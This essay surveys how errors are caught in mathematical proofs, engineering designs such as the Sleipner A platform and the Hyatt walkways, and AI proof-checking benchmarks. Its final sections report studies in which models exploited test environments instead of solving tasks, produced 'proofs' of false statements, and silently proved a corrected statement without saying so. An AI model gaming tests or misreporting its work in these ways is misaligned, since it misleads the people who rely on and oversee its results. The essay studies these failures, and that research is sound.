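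| Kapranov and Voevodsky, shapes of spaces | Simpson: counterexample | 7 years | Theorem false |
| Wiles, Fermat's Last Theorem | Katz: gap in one step | About 2 months | Repaired after a year |
| Babai, graph isomorphism | Helfgott: error in the running time | 14 months | Repaired in 5 days |
| Kempe, four colours | Heawood: recolouring method fails | 11 years | Weaker theorem survived |

In these cases, Wiles and Babai repaired their local errors, but nobody rescued a proof that faced a correct global objection, as Tao's distinction suggests. A commenter on Lipton's blog described a young professor at Berkeley who thought he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeta function, and phoned his former supervisor, Serge Lang. Lang asked which properties of the zeta function he had used. He then replied that another function has all the same properties but does not satisfy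 the conclusion, which meant that fixing details could not save the proof.

An error in a single step is not always repairable. Kempe's error was in one step, but nobody could make his proof work for four colours. Deolalikar used one term in two senses, a specific mistake that critics could point to, but correcting it left a gap as large as the original problem. Whether a local error can be repaired seems to depend on whether the author needed the full strength of the failed step. Voevodsky's false lemma was stronger than he needed, so a weaker one could replace it.

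The type of objection may also depend on how plausible the work looked at first. Experts are more likely to look for a quick refutation of an unlikely claim, and to spend months on the details of a proof they expect to be right. Wiles and Babai might have been able to repair their proofs because the work was good, which would also explain why critics had to read closely to find the errors. Six cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

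Objectors can also be wrong. In the 18th century, Giovanni Saccheri tried to prove Euclid's parallel postulate by assuming that it was false and looking for a contradiction. He derived strange results, such as a limit to the area of a triangle, and rejected the assumption as "repugnant to the nature of straight lines". His results are now theorems of hyperbolic geometry. Close readers raise false alarms too. Kurt Heegner's 1952 solution to a problem of Gauss's had a gap, and mathematicians did not accept it until Harold Stark showed in 1969 how to fill the gap.

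### What these cases cannot show about rates

Famous cases can show that a type of error happens, but not how often. Lipton writes that he rejects his own attempted proofs "all too often" because they would prove too much. Those attempts never become public, so the public record contains very few of the errors that this check catches. It also leaves out small mistakes that authors quietly correct and errors that nobody has found.

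It isn't clear how much more common flawed proofs of true theorems are than proofs of false ones. A counterexample is enough to expose a false theorem, but if the theorem is true, somebody has to find the flaw in the argument. Suppose 900 flawed proofs have true conclusions and 100 have false ones. If readers find the error in 5% of the first group and 50% of the second, the known errors will include 45 proofs of true theorems and 50 of false ones, although the first kind is nine times as common. Gwern's impression that most flawed proofs have true conclusions could therefore be an underestimate. But false theorems can also go unnoticed for a long time. Josip Plemelj published a solution to one of Hilbert's problems in 1908 and died in 1967 still believing it, 22 years before Andrei Bolibrukh found a counterexample.

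Gwern also quotes a remark that Richard Hamming attributed to Ralph Boas, an editor of *Mathematical Reviews*, a journal that summarises new papers. Boas supposedly said that most new results are true but perhaps half of the proofs are wrong. This is a second-hand recollection of one editor's guess, and Gwern acknowledges that most of the evidence on this subject is anecdotal. A real estimate would require specialists to check every step of a random sample of published proofs.

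## Engineering failures that a rough calculation would or would not have caught

An error in a published proof can go unnoticed for decades, but a structure that is too weak may collapse, and investigators then look for the mistake that caused it. We can use their findings to ask whether a short calculation would have prevented the disaster. Sleipner A, the Norwegian platform whose designers relied on a mistaken computer model, is a good case because the number the model got wrong is easy to work out by hand.

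### The sinking of Sleipner A

The platform's concrete base was 110 metres high and consisted of 24 hollow cells, four of which extended upwards as shafts to carry the deck. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) explains that builders lower such a base into a fjord until it is almost submerged, float the deck over it, and pump water out so that the base rises and lifts the deck. During this operation the base is about 20 metres deeper than it will be in service, so the water pressure is at its highest. The base has to float, so designers can't make the walls much thicker and therefore work with small safety margins.

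On 23 August 1991, a crew was lowering the base in a fjord near Stavanger and had about 5 metres to go when they heard a loud bang. Water poured in faster than the pumps could remove it, at almost 1,000 tonnes a minute according to Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen*. The base sank about 18 minutes later and imploded on the way down. Everyone on board escaped. The structure had cost 180 million dollars, and the total loss was about 700 million.

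The wall that broke belonged to a *tricell*, one of 32 small triangular spaces between the cells. The tricells were open at the top, so water filled them and pressed on their walls. Engineers express this pressure as the height of water that would produce it. The wall had to withstand 70 metres of water with a safety factor of 1.5, so it should not have failed below 105 metres, but it failed at about 65 metres.

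The designers had underestimated the load and overestimated the wall's strength. Their computer model underestimated the *shear* at the ends of the wall, the force that tends to make the wall slide past its supports. Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991) reports that the calculated shear was only 53% of the correct value, according to an inquiry by Statoil, the state oil company that operated the field. The designers then checked this shear against a strength formula from the 1977 Norwegian concrete code, which exaggerated how much compression helps a wall resist shear. The code's rules predicted that the wall would fail at 120 metres.

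As a result, the designers ended the *stirrups*, steel ties through the thickness of a wall that strengthen it against shear, just below the part of the wall that broke. Collins and colleagues calculated that continuing them upwards would have let the tricell withstand about 20 metres more water. That would have been enough to get the base through the operation, but not to reach the required 105 metres.

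### How the model lost almost half of the load

The designers' model divided the base into 23,000 blocks, called finite elements, and calculated the forces on each. *The Loss of the Sleipner A Platform*, a student paper by Barry (2013), describes two problems with the analysis of the tricells. Some blocks were skewed, which makes the calculated stresses inaccurate. The program also gave only one stress value for each block, so the analysts had to estimate the shear at the end of the wall by extending a parabola through the values they had, but the shear in an evenly loaded wall changes along a straight line.

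NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), a benchmark problem from an association for engineering simulation, repeats the analysis on a simplified tricell. With rectangular blocks, the shear stress is zero in the middle of the wall and 2.27 units halfway from there to the end. A straight line through those two values gives 4.55 units at the end, which is correct. With skewed blocks like those in the Sleipner model, the stress is already wrong by about 48% where the program calculates it.

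An engineer can find the right value without a computer. If water presses evenly on a wall fixed at both ends, the supports together must push back as hard as the water, or the wall would move. By symmetry, each end carries half the load, so the shear there is half the pressure times the span. The span in the NAFEMS model is 5 metres, so the shear is 2.5 units for every unit of pressure. At a depth of 65 metres, seawater exerts a pressure of about 0.65 meganewtons per square metre, which gives a shear of about 1.6 meganewtons for each metre of the wall's height, roughly the weight of 165 tonnes.

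If the designers' model was wrong by the same proportion at this depth, it would have given less than 0.9 meganewtons at each end. The two ends together would then carry about 1.7 meganewtons, while the water pushes with 3.3. An engineer who added up the forces would see that almost half of the load was missing.

A Fermi estimate accurate to within a factor of ten could not have revealed this error, because the model was wrong by a factor of only about 1.9. The hand calculation can reveal it, because it works out the pressure from the depth and takes the span from the drawings instead of guessing them. NAFEMS notes that this method gives the exact shear in the idealised wall but only approximate bending and compression, because those depend on how much the supports give way.

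Engineers could also have got the right shear from the same kind of computer analysis. Finite-element programs calculate forces at the corners of the blocks as well as stresses inside them. In the NAFEMS model, the corner forces balance the water pressure no matter how coarse the blocks are, so adding them up gives the correct shear even when the shear calculated from the stresses is wrong.

### Where the engineers looked

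The software compared load with strength at several thousand places in the structure for several hundred combinations of loads. Engineers could not repeat these roughly one million comparisons by hand, so they used the results to choose critical places to check manually. At the ends of the tricell walls, the calculated load was too low and the calculated strength too high, so those places did not appear critical. The engineers could have done every planned hand calculation correctly without checking the wall that broke.

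A hand calculation doesn't repeat the software's arithmetic, but it isn't fully independent if engineers use the software's results to choose where to do it. The engineers would have had a better chance of catching the error if they had chosen a few places some other way. Suppose 5% of the places in the structure were at the ends of tricell walls. If the engineers had picked 50 places at random and calculated the shear at each by hand, they would have had a 92% chance of including at least one of these ends.

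Statoil's inquiry criticised both kinds of checking. According to the Oil & Gas Journal, it found few independent evaluations of the main analysis results and too little control over the separate steps in the computerised design. Collins and colleagues add that the project's expensive and very formal quality assurance procedures did not detect the errors. Such procedures can confirm that people followed the planned steps and signed the documents even if no one has asked whether the supports carry the whole load.

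Comparing Sleipner with earlier platforms would probably have made the designers more confident. Platforms of this type stood in up to 300 metres of water, and Sleipner was meant for a site only 82 metres deep, according to SINTEF, the research institute that advised the inquiry. The designers also used software developed for those earlier platforms. But a good record is weak evidence that the software is right about a wall with a different shape or reinforcement.

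A second platform base, Draugen, was under construction at the time, and Industriminne reports that its design contained the same analysis error. Comparing the two designs would therefore not have revealed the error. Shell, which was in charge of Draugen, stopped work on the base and ordered new analyses from its own staff and outside experts. After about three months, the new analyses agreed with the builder's full-scale tests, and work resumed. Shell's manager for the base said that from then on he had independent experts test all the important conclusions.

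### Whether the hand calculation would have saved the platform

Collins and colleagues recommend that engineers always do simple hand calculations, both to check the computer and to understand the design. NAFEMS goes further, claiming that hand calculation would have been sufficient for the tricell. Statoil's inquiry, however, concluded that even correct forces would not have led to a correct design, because the joint between the walls needed its own detailed analysis. The designers had instead given the joint the same shear reinforcement as the walls next to it. SINTEF also blames both the faulty analysis and steel bars that were not anchored firmly enough in the concrete. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (Ivar, 1997) gives a similar explanation.

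Even for the wall itself, the answer depends on whether the code's prediction of 120 metres uses the correct shear or the designers' value, which Collins and colleagues do not state. The next table shows the difference this makes, assuming that the predicted depth falls in proportion as the shear rises. This assumption is approximate because the strength formula also depends on compression.

| Shear behind the 120 m | Code's prediction with the designers' shear | Code's prediction with the correct shear | Does the wall meet the 105 m requirement with the correct shear? |
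|---|---|---|---|
| Correct value | about 225 m | 120 m | Yes |
| Designers' value | 120 m | about 64 m | No |

The 120-metre figure more likely came from the correct shear than from the designers' shear. If it came from the designers' shear, the hand calculation would have exposed the danger, because the code would then have predicted failure at about the depth where the wall broke. But that would mean the formula was roughly right, and Collins and colleagues treat the prediction as evidence that it overestimates strength. *The Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Selby, Vecchio and Collins, 1997) also calls the similar American rules "very unconservative", meaning unsafe.

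On that reading, an engineer who calculated the shear correctly and then applied the code would have approved the wall. The hand calculation might still have helped, because it would have reduced the apparent margin over the requirement from more than double to 14%. That could have put the wall on the list of critical places and led somebody to examine the joint.

A cruder estimate of strength might have worked better. In *Evaluation of Shear Design Procedures for Reinforced Concrete Members under Axial Compression*, Collins and Gupta (2001) compared test results for 24 pieces of reinforced concrete with the American code, whose shear rules had influenced the Norwegian ones. The code's detailed method could lead to unsafe designs when compression was high, while its simple method was conservative and more consistent.

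The basic American limit on shear stress in concrete without stirrups, in megapascals, is 0.17 times the square root of the concrete's strength. For a very strong concrete of 70 megapascals, the limit is 1.4. The wall in the NAFEMS model is 0.55 metres thick, so a shear of 1.6 meganewtons per metre is an average stress of about 3 megapascals. The limit is higher when the wall is in compression, but an increase of a third would raise it only to about 1.9. An engineer using this simple method would have asked for stirrups. The method would also lead engineers to add stirrups to some walls that don't need them, but a few extra steel ties cost very little compared with a platform.

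Experts cannot rely on their impressions to judge this kind of strength. *Shear Behaviour of Thick Slabs* (Collins, Quach and Bentz, 2020) describes a competition to predict how a large concrete slab would behave in a shear test. Half of the 66 entries put the failure load between 1.5 and 5.5 times its actual value. The code's prediction for Sleipner was about 1.8 times too high, which would not have stood out among those entries.

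The designers of the replacement base went back to the hand methods of twenty years earlier, because correcting the software would have taken too long. By the time new computer results arrived, most of the structure was already standing, and it joined its deck successfully in April 1993. Barry reports that its tricell joints were 70% stronger in tests, which corresponds to about 110 metres of water. Engineers can therefore design such a base by hand, but these designers already knew which wall had failed, so their success doesn't show that the original team would have found the weakness in the same way.

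### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two walkways in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City fell onto a crowd and killed 114 people. An even simpler calculation than the one for Sleipner would have exposed the error, but only if it was done for one particular connection.

In the original design, long steel rods hung from the ceiling and supported both walkways, one above the other. Each rod passed through a beam of the upper walkway, which rested on a nut, and continued down to the lower walkway. The company making the steelwork proposed replacing each long rod with two shorter ones, so that the lower walkway would hang from the beams of the upper one. If each walkway puts a load P on each rod position, the parts carry the following loads.

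| Part | Original design | As built |
|---|---|---|
| Rod at the ceiling | 2P | 2P |
| Nut under the upper beam | P | 2P |
| Nut under the lower beam | P | P |

An engineer who estimated the total weight and compared it with the strength of the ceiling rods would get the same result for both designs. The change affects only the connection at the upper beam, where it doubles the load. An engineer would have to draw that connection and ask what hangs from it to notice this.

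The US National Bureau of Standards found that the original connection would have had only about 60% of the strength the building code required. Doubling the load reduced this to about 30%. The structural engineers had approved the steel company's drawings but later argued that designing the connection was the steel company's job. If neither side had done a calculation for this connection, rechecking the existing calculations would not have helped, but a list of every connection with its calculation would have shown that one was missing.

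### A hundred tonnes too light

On 20 March 2009, an Emirates Airbus A340-500 was about to leave Melbourne for Dubai with 257 passengers. The crew used a laptop to calculate the take-off speeds and engine thrust, but entered the aircraft's weight as 262.9 tonnes instead of 362.9. The laptop gave settings that were correct for an aircraft 100 tonnes lighter. On take-off, the aircraft struck its tail, ran past the end of the runway and damaged equipment beyond it before climbing away. It returned to Melbourne, and nobody was hurt.

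The Australian Transport Safety Bureau investigated why the pilots had not noticed. They flew several types of aircraft at very different weights, so the speeds and thrust varied widely from one flight to the next. Like the engineers who changed four features of a catapult at once, the pilots had plenty of experience but no firm idea of what the figures should be. The slow acceleration did not alert them in time either, because airliners often take off with reduced thrust, so acceleration also varies between flights. The aircraft had no system to warn them that it was accelerating too slowly. Interruptions had also disrupted the crew's usual cross-checks.

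Someone could have found the error by adding up rough weights. An A340-500 weighs about 170 tonnes empty. At 100 kilograms each, 257 passengers with their luggage add 26 tonnes. The flight takes about 14 hours and burns around 8 tonnes of fuel an hour, which adds another 112 tonnes. The total is 308 tonnes before counting cargo or reserve fuel, so 262.9 tonnes cannot be right.

This estimate can reveal an error of less than 30% because it is a sum with one large, well-known term. If the estimate of fuel use is wrong by 10%, the total changes by only 11 tonnes. Crews do not need to do this calculation before every flight, however, because they can compare the weights in the two computers. The aircraft's flight management system already had the correct weight, so this comparison would have exposed the error, provided that the pilots read both numbers instead of copying one into the other.

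### Black plastic utensils

A reader could have caught the error behind the 2024 warnings about black plastic utensils with mental multiplication. *From e-waste to living space* (Megan Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared people's estimated exposure to a flame retardant with an official reference dose of 7,000 nanograms a day per kilogram of body weight. For a 60-kilogram adult, that is 420,000 nanograms a day, but the paper gave 42,000. The estimated exposure was 34,700 nanograms a day, which is 83% of the paper's figure but only 8% of the correct one. Even with the error, the paper put the exposure just below the reference dose, but the South African universities' association reported that it was above.

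Readers could have caught the slip by comparing the printed limit with the dose per kilogram. A 10-kilogram toddler would have a limit of 70,000, higher than the one printed for an adult. Joe Schwarcz, a chemist at McGill University, noticed the mistake. The researchers corrected it and said that it did not affect their overall conclusion. Their measurements of flame retardants in the utensils were unaffected, but the comparison with the limit became much less alarming.

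### How many failures further checking could have prevented

A few well-known cases can't show how often checking would have helped. Matousek and Schneider (1976) looked at about 800 structural failures and judged whether somebody could have detected the errors in time. They concluded that the next person in the process could have found about a third of the errors by reading the documents carefully, and that additional checks could have found another half or slightly more. Further checking would probably have missed the remaining one in eight or so.

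These judgments benefit from hindsight. Once investigators know which wall broke, they can easily name a calculation that would have exposed the weakness, but the designers had thousands of places they could have checked. An additional check could probably have caught the Sleipner error, although an engineer who combined the right shear with the official strength formula might well have approved the wall.

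The survey's figures also don't measure the share of errors that checks catch, because a survey of failures leaves out every error that ordinary checks caught in time. The figures don't measure how much work the further checks would take either, since engineers would have to carry them out on every sound design as well and deal with the false alarms.

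## How well AI systems check results and steps

Researchers can give an AI model hundreds of true and false statements and count both its misses and its false alarms. Nobody has yet done this with mathematicians. Most of these models are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and write out their answers. In many tests, one model grades another, so the grading has to be checked too.

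### Grading answers, steps and whole proofs

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) trained some models on school word problems with feedback only on final answers, and others with feedback on the steps. Both kinds of model got about as many answers right, but those trained only on final answers more often used bad reasoning to reach them. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) found that, on harder problems, a grader trained to score each step was better at picking a correct solution from many attempts than one trained on final answers.

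Grading only the final answer is still the easiest method, since a program can compare it with the known answer, but it can't assess a proof. To assess proofs, researchers now ask a model either to grade the whole proof or to list its mistakes. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena testing platform, reports how three models graded solutions to the six problems of the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. People then reviewed all the solutions. The table shows the scores as percentages.

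| Author of the solutions | After human review | Graded by GPT-5.4 | Graded by Claude Opus 4.6 | Graded by Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2 | 95.8 | 95.8 | 95.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4 | 74.4 | 80.4 | 85.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0 | 47.0 | 58.9 | 66.1 |

Claude and Gemini gave too much credit to flawed proofs. This is hard to see in the first row, where even a grader that gave every proof full marks would be less than 5 points off, compared with 53 in the last row. GPT-5.4 did much better, and its totals almost match the reviewed ones. However, the reviewers worked on solutions that the models had already graded, so they may sometimes have deferred to the models, as people did with the faulty calculator.

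### Finding mistakes in research papers

Research papers are harder to check than Olympiad solutions, which are short and graded by people who know what a correct one looks like. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, introduces MathErrataBench, a test made up of 200 mathematics preprints, mostly in numerical analysis, with 717 known mistakes. Most of the mistakes are known because the authors corrected them in later versions, so they are more realistic than planted errors. Eleven models read each paper once and listed the problems they found.

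| Kind of mistake | Number | Share found by the average model |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem claims more than its proof shows | 93 | 55% |
| Proof step does not follow | 210 | 53% |
| Missing or violated assumption | 173 | 44% |
| Faulty algorithm | 75 | 36% |
| Text claims more than the mathematics shows | 131 | 35% |
| Other false statement | 35 | 32% |

The models did better on theorems and proof steps than on the surrounding text. To detect an exaggerated claim in an introduction, a model has to compare it with a result that may be many pages away. Detecting that the word "bounded" changed meaning between pages 10 and 30 requires the same kind of comparison.

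A reader could have found some of these mistakes with a top-level check, without reading the argument. One theorem claims that an error shrinks with the fourth power of the step size h, but it shrinks with the third. Halving h therefore divides the error by about 8 instead of about 16, which anyone can see by running the method with two small step sizes. One of the faulty algorithms simulates quantities that can't be negative with a random process that is negative half the time. Checking the signs of a few outputs would reveal that.

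The best model, GPT-6 Astra, found 77.4% of the mistakes, including 45 of the 47 most serious. GPT-5.6 Sol came second with 54.1%. But Astra found every known mistake in only 92 of the 200 papers, and all eleven models missed 72 of the mistakes.

These figures don't measure false alarms, because the K2 Team did not penalise models for reporting extra problems. Astra reported about 15 problems per paper, and the other models between 2 and 7. The papers average 3.6 known mistakes each, of which Astra found 2.8, so up to a dozen of its reports per paper matched nothing on the list. Some of those may be real mistakes. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), which also tests models on papers that their authors later corrected, points out that authors may not know about all their errors, or may fix some without saying so. Counting every unmatched report as a false alarm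 gives an upper limit.

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) measured false alarms and missed errors in a checker built on GPT-5, an older model. One copy of the model lists mistakes in a published AI paper, and a second copy removes those that look like false alarms. The researchers examined 316 of the remaining reported mistakes by hand and confirmed 263, or 83%. They also planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. It found 67% of the errors in formulas but only 54% of the wrong cross-references, which a program that looked up each reference might catch more reliably.

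The two percentages come from different papers and different mixes of errors, so they aren't results from a single test. The people who confirmed the checker's reports had also built it, but they looked only for mistakes with a clear right answer, which leaves less room for bias.

One of the confirmed mistakes was the size of a dataset. A paper said that the dataset had 30 million pairs of phrases and that it used the first 15 million, but the dataset has only about 0.3 million. The passage is internally consistent and the checker had no access to a search engine, so Bianchi and colleagues conclude that it must have learned the real size in training. This top-level check on a single number worked because the model happened to have information about the dataset, just as Joe Schwarcz's check worked because he knew how to multiply a dose by a body weight.

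### False premises in AI proofs

In February 2026, a group of mathematicians published First Proof, ten questions from their own research whose answers they had not yet made public. Early assessments suggested that AI systems had at least partly solved up to eight of them. The failures are more informative about checking, because the mathematicians who set the questions could say exactly where a proof went wrong.

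The first question, from Martin Hairer, is whether adding a fixed smooth function to a random field known as the Φ⁴₃ measure produces an equivalent field. Two fields are equivalent if they agree on which events have probability zero. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) describes a proof in which a model wrote that the Φ⁴₃ measure is equivalent to a simpler field, the Gaussian free field, and called this "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". Adding a smooth function to the Gaussian free field does produce an equivalent field, so if the model's claim were true, the answer would be yes.

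The "fundamental result" that the model's proof relies on is false, and the correct answer is no. Hairer identified this false claim as the crux of the failure. Everything after it follows correctly, so a reader who checked each step but accepted the claim would have passed the proof. The doctoral student had also relied on a mistake, in someone else's paper, but he could name the paper, whereas the model cited no source.

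The same audit found at least one important unsupported premise in each of the eight AI proofs it covered. In some, the model applied a real theorem in a setting where its conditions may not hold, as Fouvry did in the estimate behind the primality test. Searching for phrases like "it is a standard result" would miss some of these premises, because in another proof for the same question the model relied on one without stating it.

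The audit covered only eight proofs and did not compare them with proofs by people, who also justify steps by calling results standard. Experts disagree about when that is acceptable. When five mathematicians graded an AI solution to another problem, four accepted a step that the model justified by "standard comparison theorems for linear recurrences". The fifth rejected the solution because of that step, and they still disagreed after discussing it.

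### Proofs of false theorems

A model that checks conclusions should object when asked to prove something false. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) tested this with 504 problems from that year's mathematics competitions. A model altered each problem to ask for a proof of a plausible but false statement, and a former Olympiad medallist checked the altered problems. For example, one problem asked for the difference between the largest and smallest possible areas of a certain hexagon. The altered version asked for a proof of the false claim that the difference is 40.

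GPT-5, the best of the ten models, "proved" 29.0% of the false statements. DeepSeek-V3.1 "proved" 70.2%, although it solved more of the original problems than most of the other models. Skill at mathematics generally helped, but it did not guarantee that a model would detect a false statement.

GPT-5 was more likely to go along with a false statement when the mathematics was too hard for it. It accepted 47.7% of the altered proof problems when it could not solve the original, and 21.5% when it could. In the latter cases, it could prove the true statement but still produced a supposed proof of the false one. As with the engineers and the eight-run plan, knowing enough to object did not ensure that it would.

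Telling DeepSeek-V3.1 to check the problem before solving it reduced its rate of false proofs by about 34 percentage points. Most of the improvement came from answers in which the model corrected the statement without saying so and proved the corrected version. That is better than a false proof, but a user who doesn't compare the two statements may think the original is true. Asking models how confident they were helped much less. When two models answered each question 16 times, choosing the answer with the highest or lowest stated confidence reduced the rate by at most 6.4 points.

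The problems in this test were at school and undergraduate level. MathArena has a similar test, BrokenArXiv, based on abstracts of research papers from February to April 2026. GPT-5.5 avoided claiming a proof in 71.7% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 37.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 4.5%. The difference between the two OpenAI models suggests that newer models may do better still. The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems* describes the same weakness in models on another test, SOOHAK, which includes some problems with no solution.

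A model may "prove" a false statement because it can't recognize that the statement is false, or because it doesn't check. To distinguish between these explanations, the MathArena researchers showed three models both the true and the false versions of 56 of the statements and asked only which were true.

| Model | Does not claim a proof when asked to prove a false statement | Calls a false statement false | Calls a true statement false |
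|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8% | 60.7% | 18.7% |
| GLM 5.1 | 12.1% | 49.1% | 36.6% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 7.1% | 41.1% | 47.3% |

All three models did far better on the false statements when asked whether they were true. Much of Gemini's problem in the first column was therefore that it didn't check whether the statements were true. The other two models seem mostly unable to tell true statements from false ones. Step 3.5 Flash called true statements false slightly more often than it did false statements, so its verdicts were useless, and its 41.1% reflects little more than a tendency to answer "false".

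Even Gemini's verdict that a statement is false is fairly weak evidence, because it gives that verdict only about three times as often for false statements as for true ones. If 100 of every 1,000 statements it checks are false, it would flag about 61 of those, but also about 168 of the 900 true ones, so only about one in four flagged statements would be false. The Belgian doctors' bad feeling about a child was stronger evidence, because it was about 25 times as common in serious cases as in other cases.

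### Correct proofs of the wrong problem

A model can also prove a true statement that is not the one people wanted. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini model, on 700 problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a website listed as open. Aletheia included a verifier that checks proofs written in ordinary language. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports the results when people graded the 212 answers that the verifier had accepted.

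| Grade | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but not an answer to the intended problem | 50 |
| Correct answer to the intended problem | 13 |
| Too ambiguous to grade | 12 |

People could grade 200 of the answers, and 137 of those were flawed. A perfect check of each step would have removed the flawed answers and passed the other 63, even though 50 of them answered the wrong question. The researchers could not grade all 700 answers, so nobody knows how many good ones the verifier rejected.

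Most of the 50 came from ambiguous terms. For example, "convolution" can mean combining pairs of numbers with a given sum or pairs with a given product, and nobody had told Aletheia which conventions the website used. In other cases the website had miscopied a problem or left out a condition. In Problem 75, Erdős himself had made the mistake. Aletheia solved the problem as he had printed it in one paper, which was nontrivial, but outside experts then pointed out that he had meant something else.

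The team at first believed that nine of the 13 successful solutions were new, but after searching the literature and asking experts, it counted only four. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, still gives five, the number in an earlier version of the study. The team found that checking whether a problem was the intended one, and whether somebody had already solved it, took longer than checking the proofs.

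Machine-checked proofs do not solve this problem. Lean is a program that tests every step of a proof written in a formal language, and for practical purposes it never accepts a bad step. But it only tests whether the proof establishes the formal statement, which somebody has to write correctly.

Late in 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle produced a Lean proof of a version of Erdős Problem 124. The problem asks, for example, whether every large enough number is a sum of distinct powers of 3, distinct powers of 4 and distinct powers of 7. The version Aristotle proved counts 1 as a power of each base, which makes it much easier to fill small gaps between the sums. The proof did not settle the harder version, which excludes the 1s and which Erdős and three colleagues posed in 1996.

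Problem 728 shows how an omission can make a hard question trivial. The task is to find whole numbers a, b and n such that a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where a! means the product of all whole numbers up to a, and a + b exceeds n by more than C log n for some constant C. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of open problems written in Lean, notes that the source had left out an upper limit on a + b. Without that limit, a and b can both equal n. The two products are then identical, so one divides the other, and a + b exceeds n by n, which is more than C log n when n is large. Erdős wanted a + b to be only slightly larger than n, which rules out this answer for large n.

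People discussing Problem 728 online worked out what Erdős had probably meant. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), an AI system had already solved one reading of the vague original problem. Kevin Barreto, who was running the system, asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether the argument could also handle the intended version. It could, and Aristotle produced the Lean proof. The AI systems did the mathematics, but people noticed that the first result might not answer the question.

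People who collect problems for AI tests now look for such flaws in advance. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) dropped a version of Vaught's conjecture because an AI model could "prove" it in one line by assuming the continuum hypothesis. The conjecture is that the number of certain structures is never strictly between the number of whole numbers and the number of real numbers. The continuum hypothesis, which the usual axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute, is that no number at all lies between those two. The MathArena researchers guard against a related trick in their Lean test, where a model could change the theorem to something easier. Before checking a proof, they replace the theorem at the top of the model's file with the original.

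A machine-checked proof doesn't satisfy every mathematician. The set theorist Karagila (2026) wrote on his blog that he was not impressed by an OpenAI preprint on the Partition Principle, a statement about infinite sets, and that he did not intend to read the Lean proof ChatGPT had written. Some readers thought his not reading the proof was a reason to ignore his other criticisms. Ignoring them would be fair if he had doubted a particular step, since Lean could settle that, but not if he doubted the theorem's importance.

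### When the test itself is wrong

Researchers usually judge an AI system by testing its final output, but the tests can also be wrong, most likely where the system appears to do worst. In 2025 the MathArena researchers collected competition problems that the best models of the time could not solve. Late in the process, they checked the 24 problems they had more carefully and found errors in the question or the official solution for 12 of them.

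Selection can explain why the share is as large as half. Suppose that 5% of competition problems are flawed, and that models fail on all of those and on 5% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 problems, they would fail on 50 flawed problems and about 48 sound ones. About half the problems in a test made up of these failures would then be flawed, even though 95% of the original problems were sound. Cases where a good system disagrees with the answer key are therefore likely to include many mistakes in the key.

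A test can also reject a right answer because of how the model presents it. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never put its answer in the box where the grading program looked for it, however detailed the instructions were. The researchers eventually had the program ask for the answer again in the right format. A limit on running code can also make a score a poor guide to whether a model can solve the problems. In another test, the researchers let models run code at most 20 times per problem. After a user suggested that this was holding some of them back, they raised the limit to 200, and one model's score rose from 25% to 50%.

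Other tests accept work they should reject. The K2 Team gave its largest model 89 tasks at a computer terminal, eight times each, and automatic tests passed 500 of the 712 attempts (70.2%). The team then had another AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read the full record of each passing attempt. It judged that in 24 of them the tested model had exploited something in the test environment instead of solving the task as intended. Counting those as failures lowers the score to 66.9%.

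Neither figure is definitive. The tests checked only the result, and the AI judge had to decide from the record what counted as cheating, which depends partly on how cheating is defined. The judge may also have missed some cases or wrongly flagged others. All 24 cases came from 10 of the tasks, so repairing those tasks might be more useful than arguing about the score.

### Systems of several agents

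In an AI pipeline, one component's output becomes the next one's input, so all these failures can occur in the same job. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) classifies the failures found in records of such systems at work. Some systems failed despite having a verifier, because the verifier's checks were too narrow.

In ChatDev, several AI agents play the roles of people at a software company. When asked for a chess program, ChatDev checked that the code compiled but not that the program followed the rules of chess, so a program that let a rook move diagonally could have passed. When researchers added a check of whether the result met the overall goal, the share of programming tasks that ChatDev completed rose from 25.0% to 40.6%. This is a large gain from one change, but it comes from one system and a small set of tasks, and ChatDev still failed most of them.

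A final check must also reliably tell right from wrong, and adding another AI call may not achieve that. Petrov and colleagues had two models write four answers to each false theorem and choose the best of their own answers. The rate at which they "proved" false theorems fell by only 5.4 and 8.6 points. Often, at least one of the four answers had rejected the theorem, but the model chose a false proof instead. The models may have favored longer arguments that looked more complete.

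In a follow-up to BrokenArXiv, the MathArena researchers let each model criticise and revise its proof up to twice, which worked better for some models than for others.

| Model | Avoids a false proof, first attempt | After criticism and revision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8% | 34.8% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 7.1% | 27.8% |
| GLM 5.1 | 12.1% | 12.5% |

The researchers read the failures and found that the models mostly tried to repair the flawed proof rather than reconsider the statement. No repair can succeed if the theorem is false, so each round only replaces one mistake with another that may be harder to see. Gemini did much better when it was asked only whether a statement was true, in a single question with no revisions.

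The apparent source of the statement also matters. Petrov and colleagues edited some conversations so that a model appeared to have proposed the false theorem, then asked it for a proof. The models accepted the false theorem even more often than before, by up to 15.6 percentage points. The last component of a pipeline is often in that position, because it has to check a conclusion from earlier calls to the same model.

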